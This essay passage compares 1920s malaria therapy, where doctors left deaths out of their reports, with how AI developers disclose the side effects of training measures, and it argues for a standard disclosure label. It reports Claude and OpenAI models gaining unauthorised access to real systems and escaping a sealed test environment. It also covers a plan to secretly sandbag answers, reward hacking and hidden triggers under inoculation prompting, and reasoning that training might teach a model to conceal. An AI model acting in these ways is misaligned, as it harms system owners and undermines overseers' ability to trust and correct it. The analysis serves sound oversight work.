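Survival figures don't measure this benefit. It also complicates the picture of psychiatrists forcing a dangerous treatment on helpless people. Baur similarly found that many patients and relatives in Devon welcomed the new physical treatments of the period, which were often their only hope.

But willing patients were not necessarily informed. Those who asked for malaria had probably heard the published success rates, which exaggerated the benefit. Jamrozik and Selgelid also doubt that everyone with neurosyphilis could have understood what they were agreeing to, even when asked for consent, because the disease damages the mind.

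### Who could consent to an AI measure

Someone who chooses an experimental model, knowing that nobody can explain one of its safety measures, can accept the risk for themselves but not for others. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in a test when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026.

No developer could get signed consent from everyone whom a widely used model might harm, so somebody has to decide on their behalf, as relatives did in Devon. Elected governments have the best claim to make that decision, and Amodei's proposal would give them the power to block some training. But the relatives in Devon signed without knowing the risks, and officials would do the same if they knew only what a developer chose to tell them.

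Since 1996 the FDA has allowed some emergency medicine trials on patients who cannot consent in time, such as people whose hearts have stopped. Researchers must consult the communities where they plan to run the trial, announce its risks and expected benefits before it begins, and publish the results afterwards. An AI developer could do all of this before using an unexplained measure in a public model.

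The FDA also requires that the patients have a life-threatening condition, that existing treatments be unproven or unsatisfactory, and that the patients themselves might benefit. People with general paresis in the 1920s would have met the first two requirements, and perhaps the third. Most people who use an AI model today would not meet the first.

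## Whether those who apply a treatment disclose its harms

Patients, relatives and governments can weigh only the risks they know about. In Vienna and Mont Park, the doctors who introduced malaria therapy left deaths out of their published results, and other hospitals adopted the treatment after reading those results. AI developers in 2026 disclose a good deal more than these doctors did, but they also decide most of what outsiders see.

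### Three deaths in Vienna

Wagner-Jauregg mistakenly infected four patients with tropical malaria because he had not examined the donor's blood under a microscope. Three of them died. According to Fiolet and Daey Ouwens, neither he nor his assistant Gerstmann reported the deaths at the time. Wagner-Jauregg described them later in his memoirs.

Fiolet and Daey Ouwens write that the blood contained *Plasmodium vivax*. This must be a slip, because they also write that the patients caught malaria tropica, which is caused by *Plasmodium falciparum*. Helmchen (2021), in *Nutzen und Risiken psychiatrischen Handelns und das Selbstbestimmungsrecht des Patienten*, also attributes the deaths to malaria tropica. Hospitals went on to use *vivax*, so a reader who thought it had killed three patients out of four would badly misjudge the later treatment.

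Someone who knew only about the first ten patients would have counted one death (10%), but including the next four brings the total to four deaths among 14 patients (29%). One could defend leaving out the three later deaths, since those patients did not get the treatment Wagner-Jauregg was recommending, but every hospital that adopted malaria therapy had to find infected blood somewhere and could make the same mistake. A warning to check the blood first, with the reason for it, might have been the most useful sentence in the early reports. Wagner-Jauregg had learned this himself, and when he resumed the work he used only blood from confirmed cases of tertian malaria.

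The omission made the treatment look safer for a long time. In his Nobel speech of December 1927, Wernstedt called tertian malaria "a relatively innocuous disease" when correctly treated, and mentioned no deaths from the therapy. The forum post *Curing insanity with malaria* gives a general death rate of 5–20%, but its account of the first patients mentions only the one death among the original nine.

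### What Ellery told the coroner

The documents at Mont Park give conflicting counts of the patients who died of the malignant strain in mid-1927, a few months before Wernstedt's speech. Clayton could establish only that between four and six died. Ellery mostly avoided the subject in his publications, mentioning the deaths once and understating the number.

Ellery then treated 90 patients with a milder strain and published a figure of zero for deaths "due to or during treatment". In the state's annual report, he added that five patients had died after improving. Clayton found that 14 of the involuntary patients had died by the end of June 1929, four of them within about six weeks of inoculation. Another man, aged 38, was missing from Ellery's list. He arrived on 28 February 1928, was given malaria the next day and died two weeks later.

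Malaria did not necessarily kill all 15 patients. Five others with neurosyphilis died at Mont Park in the same period without receiving malaria therapy. But Ellery had claimed that nobody died even during treatment, and one of the men on his list died nine days after the injection. Wolff and colleagues reported that schizophrenia patients in Vienna in the 1950s and 1960s who were infected by injection into a muscle had their first fever after about nine days on average. The Mont Park patient may therefore have died of something else before his malaria had properly begun, and someone with no stake in the answer should have investigated.

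The law required a coroner's inquest whenever a certified patient died, and Ellery wrote most of the medical reports for these inquests. According to Clayton's list of the 15 patients, the reports mention malaria for seven and omit it for eight, including three of the five who died soonest after inoculation. In some cases Ellery referred vaguely to "special treatment". A coroner who read that would have had no reason to ask whether an infection given by the hospital had caused the death. The inquests were the state's independent check on the asylum's doctors, but the coroner depended on those doctors for the facts.

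### Why he may have kept quiet

Clayton thinks Ellery was probably afraid of censure. In 1924 a Royal Commission had investigated allegations that he was cruel to patients and experimented on them, and it only partly cleared him. The newspapers treated him harshly, and his superiors then moved him to Sunbury, "for his sins" as he put it. Malaria therapy revived his career. He got the post at Mont Park, a more prestigious hospital, and in 1928 the University of Melbourne invited him to give a lecture series, which he considered a singular honour for a man of 31. He made a silent film of the malaria clinic to show his audiences. With this history, he had much to lose if people heard that patients were dying after he had deliberately infected them.

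His profession also gained respect. Ellery recalled that malaria raised the status of asylum doctors "from that of custodians to clinicians", and that other doctors began to invite them to medical meetings. Kaplan, writing in Psychiatric Times, quotes a description of the treatment as "the first plank over the moat" between asylum doctors and the rest of medicine. Colleagues who enjoyed this new respect may not have wanted to examine the deaths too closely.

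Wagner-Jauregg's reasons for leaving out the Vienna deaths are less clear. He had been hoping to find such a treatment for thirty years, which may have been a motive. The historians quoted here don't report any earlier scandal that would explain the omission.

Some doctors were more open about the deaths. At the 1929 Australian congress where Ellery presented his results, several psychiatrists raised concerns about deaths from malaria. Prendergast, who worked at Mont Park in the 1930s, published a death rate of 12% and still recommended the treatment. The hospital's reports mention malaria therapy until 1947. An honest count of deaths would therefore probably not have ended the therapy, but it would have helped doctors compare it with tryparsamide alone, which some at the congress thought also gave good results.

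### What developers publish about side effects

A system card describes the finished model, so readers can learn how often that model misbehaved in tests, but usually not how much any one training measure contributed to that result or what harm it did. System cards also have no standard section where developers must say if they don't know why a measure works.

Anthropic disclosed more about individual faults in its August 2026 account of its alignment and security work. It described an honesty reward that taught Claude Mythos Preview to add too many caveats, and an accident involving written reasoning. Anthropic tries hard not to reward or penalise this reasoning in training, because doing so might teach a model to hide what it is thinking, but several configuration errors caused "a fraction of runs" to do so. Such hiding would be particularly worrying because people read the reasoning to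 check whether a model is behaving. Anthropic did not give the size of the fraction or name the models.

The company also disclosed more serious harm. In July it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and in August it wrote that flaws in its own training tasks may have contributed. Ellery never published a comparable account of harm to his patients.

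The August account discusses cheating in training at length but doesn't mention inoculation prompting, which Anthropic had reported using nine months earlier to limit the effects of such cheating. Readers could not learn from it whether Anthropic still used the method or had looked for the hidden triggers that researchers described in April.

Anthropic's July investigation also shows how one company's disclosure can help others. OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the three incidents. Anthropic then paused its outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and asked every organisation that ran them to adopt stricter practices. If Wagner-Jauregg had promptly published the three deaths among his patients, other hospitals might likewise have checked their blood supply. By 1927 Mont Park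 could probably have learned of the danger from other sources, so a fuller report from Vienna might not have saved its patients.

### Hidden changes to Claude Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable. Anthropic's terms of service did not allow customers to use the model for "frontier LLM development", meaning building the most advanced language models. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes how Anthropic planned to enforce this. If a classifier, a program that sorts requests into types, found prohibited work, Anthropic would silently make Fable's answers worse. It might alter the prompt, steer the model's internal activity, or give the model a little extra training.

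Forethought thinks this plausibly broke a commitment in Claude's constitution, where Anthropic had written that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". (Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can.) After a public outcry, Anthropic changed the policy. When the classifier detects this kind of work, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, now answers instead, and the customer can see the switch.

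Anthropic had disclosed the policy but intended to hide each use of it. Even a customer who had read the whole card could not have told whether a bad answer came from the model's limits or from deliberate interference. Classifiers make mistakes, and a customer whose innocent request set off this one would have received poor help and had little reason to complain to Anthropic. Regulators learn about a drug's harms largely because patients know they have taken it. A company that hides a measure from the people it affects loses most of their reports, so it may underestimate how often the measure goes wrong.

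Outside researchers would have had trouble too. Someone who asked Fable for help with an experiment on how language models are trained might have published results from a degraded model without knowing it.

The outcry was possible only because Anthropic had described its plan. Forethought points out that a company could make other hidden changes without disclosing them, and that outsiders would rarely find out if it applied them to a small group of users, or even one person, and withdrew them quickly. Forethought therefore wants companies to promise not to use such undisclosed changes, and to apply documents like Claude's constitution to the whole system that customers use, including its classifiers, and not just to the trained model. An employee who discovered a hidden change would then have a clear reason to report it. These promises would be easy to make, but until outsiders can verify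 them, they would depend on employees willing to speak up.

### METR and the factor of two

Anthropic also publishes periodic reports on the risks of its models. In the August 2026 report, which runs to 186 pages, the company disclosed that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In Don't Worry About the Vase's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger admits to having been wrong to be sceptical of these reports at first. The blogger says Anthropic revealed many things that it did not have to, some of them alarming, and thinks moderately better of the company, assuming it was not "silently omitting the worst of it."

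Anyone who read Ellery's papers in 1929 had to make the same assumption. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, partly checked Anthropic's report by reading a private version of it along with a lot of other unpublished material.

One section dealt with how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company's safety policy has a threshold for such acceleration, so it mattered whether the speed-up had reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the section. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators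 implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones.

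Anthropic's public sentence was much closer to the truth than Ellery's figure of zero, and the company shared its doubts with an evaluator who was free to criticise it. The figure of 1.97 was below two, but by far less than the uncertainty in any such estimate. A reader who saw only the public sentence would have thought the threshold was still some way off, when the company itself was not sure it was.

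METR had also found fault with the previous report, from February. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

The public could see much less of the evidence than METR could. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

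An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to do serious harm on their own initiative. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. However, the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report, so they assessed Anthropic's argument without seeing most of the evidence behind it. METR later got much better access, but it also had much more material that it could not publish.

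Even so, readers of METR's assessment know that evidence was removed, roughly what kind, and by whom, whereas the coroner at Mont Park did not know that anything was missing from Ellery's reports.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also need to be able to talk to the company's own researchers. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

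The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied to it. OpenAI may be right that the researchers broke a policy. A company has legitimate secrets, and a well-meaning employee can mishandle them. But a policy can be so broad that nobody could give an evaluator useful information without breaking it. OpenAI could resolve part of the doubt by publishing its rules for what staff may tell evaluators, without revealing anything about the three cases.

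Whoever is right, other employees have now seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute that involved an outside evaluator, and some will probably be more careful about what they disclose. At Mont Park, the nurses and junior doctors knew which patients had been given malaria and when, but to correct Ellery's reports to the coroner, they would have had to contradict the doctor in charge of the clinic.

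### Reasons for keeping some details back

Some secrecy protects the public. With inoculation prompting, the exact wording of the training instruction can trigger the unwanted behavior, as it did in the experiment with the hidden Hitler persona, so a developer who published its instruction would be telling attackers what to type. The visible switch from Claude Fable to an older model carries a similar risk, because a customer who can see that a request has set off the classifier can keep rewording it until it gets through.

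Anthropic's reason for removing evidence from METR's assessment is also a serious one. If its methods for speeding up research spread, every developer might move faster and have less time to study its safety measures. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more. METR writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. Removing the evidence kept it from other experts who might have helped interpret it.

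These arguments mostly concern how a system works or how to defeat its safeguards, and rarely apply to a count of the harm. No rival hospital could have exploited the number of people who died after Ellery infected them. Similarly, a developer can usually publish how often a measure fails without explaining how to make it fail. It can give the more dangerous details to a regulator or evaluator in confidence, and say publicly that it has done so.

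Voluntary disclosure can penalise honest companies, because a developer that publishes its accidents may look more careless than one that had the same accidents and kept quiet. Drug companies face less of this problem because every manufacturer has to fill in the same label.

### A label for a safety measure

The FDA requires manufacturers to state on a drug's label when its mechanism is unknown, as the manufacturer of modafinil does. Doctors can still learn from the modafinil label what the drug is for, how much to give, what side effects patients had in trials, and that it can cause rare but dangerous rashes. The FDA also requires a summary of no more than half a page at the top of the label, since few people read the whole document.

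A label of this kind would have been useful for malaria therapy by 1920. Wagner-Jauregg could have listed four deaths among the first 14 patients, three of them after he used blood he had not examined. As a precaution, he could have told doctors to examine blood under a microscope before using it.

Ellery's table had a line for deaths "due to or during treatment", and he entered zero. That wording let him decide which deaths to count. A line for every death within six months of inoculation, whatever the cause, would have left him much less discretion. An AI developer should likewise list every new problem that appeared after it introduced a measure, including those it blames on something else.

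Published research is enough to fill in most of a label for inoculation prompting:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Inoculation prompting. The developer tells the model to misbehave during training and removes the instruction before release. |
| Purpose | To limit the damage from training tasks that reward cheating, when the developer cannot correct them all. |
| Not suitable for | Bad behaviour that nobody has identified, or that the model cannot or will not produce when asked. |
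| Measured benefit | 75–90% less broad misbehaviour after reward hacking, in Anthropic's tests of November 2025. |
| Mechanism | Not fully known. The instruction probably leaves training with less to change. Part of the effect comes from tying the behaviour to the prompt. |
| Known side effects | Prompts that resemble the training can bring the behaviour back, as can some that ask for honesty or secure code. Two of six models became more willing to misbehave on request. Some models learned less of the intended skill. |
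| Worst published result | A hidden persona appeared almost every time under the original instruction, compared with 31% of the time in models without inoculation. |
| Use with other measures | Mostly untested. Adding harmless training examples can also hide misbehaviour. |
| Results for this model | *Developer to complete:* rate of misbehaviour with ordinary prompts, and with cues from the training. |
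| New problems since introduction | *Developer to complete,* whatever the suspected cause. |
| How to stop | Return to a checkpoint saved before the measure. Deleting the instruction does not undo the training. |
| Next review | *Developer to complete:* date of the next comparison with an untreated copy, and the result that would end use. |
| Withheld | The exact instruction, which could restore the behaviour. *Developer to complete:* which outsiders have seen it. |

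Someone deciding whether to trust a particular model would most want to read the entries that are empty. The main study of hidden triggers did not cover reinforcement learning, so even an expert cannot estimate the missing rates from published work. If a developer published a label with these entries left blank, customers and regulators would at least know what to ask for.

The label would need a date, because its entries change as new results appear. The hidden persona results, for instance, came only in April 2026. Developers use dozens of training measures and could not reasonably write a page on each, but they could start with those that have a large effect and no settled explanation.

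The developer would have to write the first draft, since nobody else has the training records. An outside evaluator should then check the entries against those records, as Clayton checked Ellery's list against the hospital's registers. The check should preferably happen while people are still using the model.
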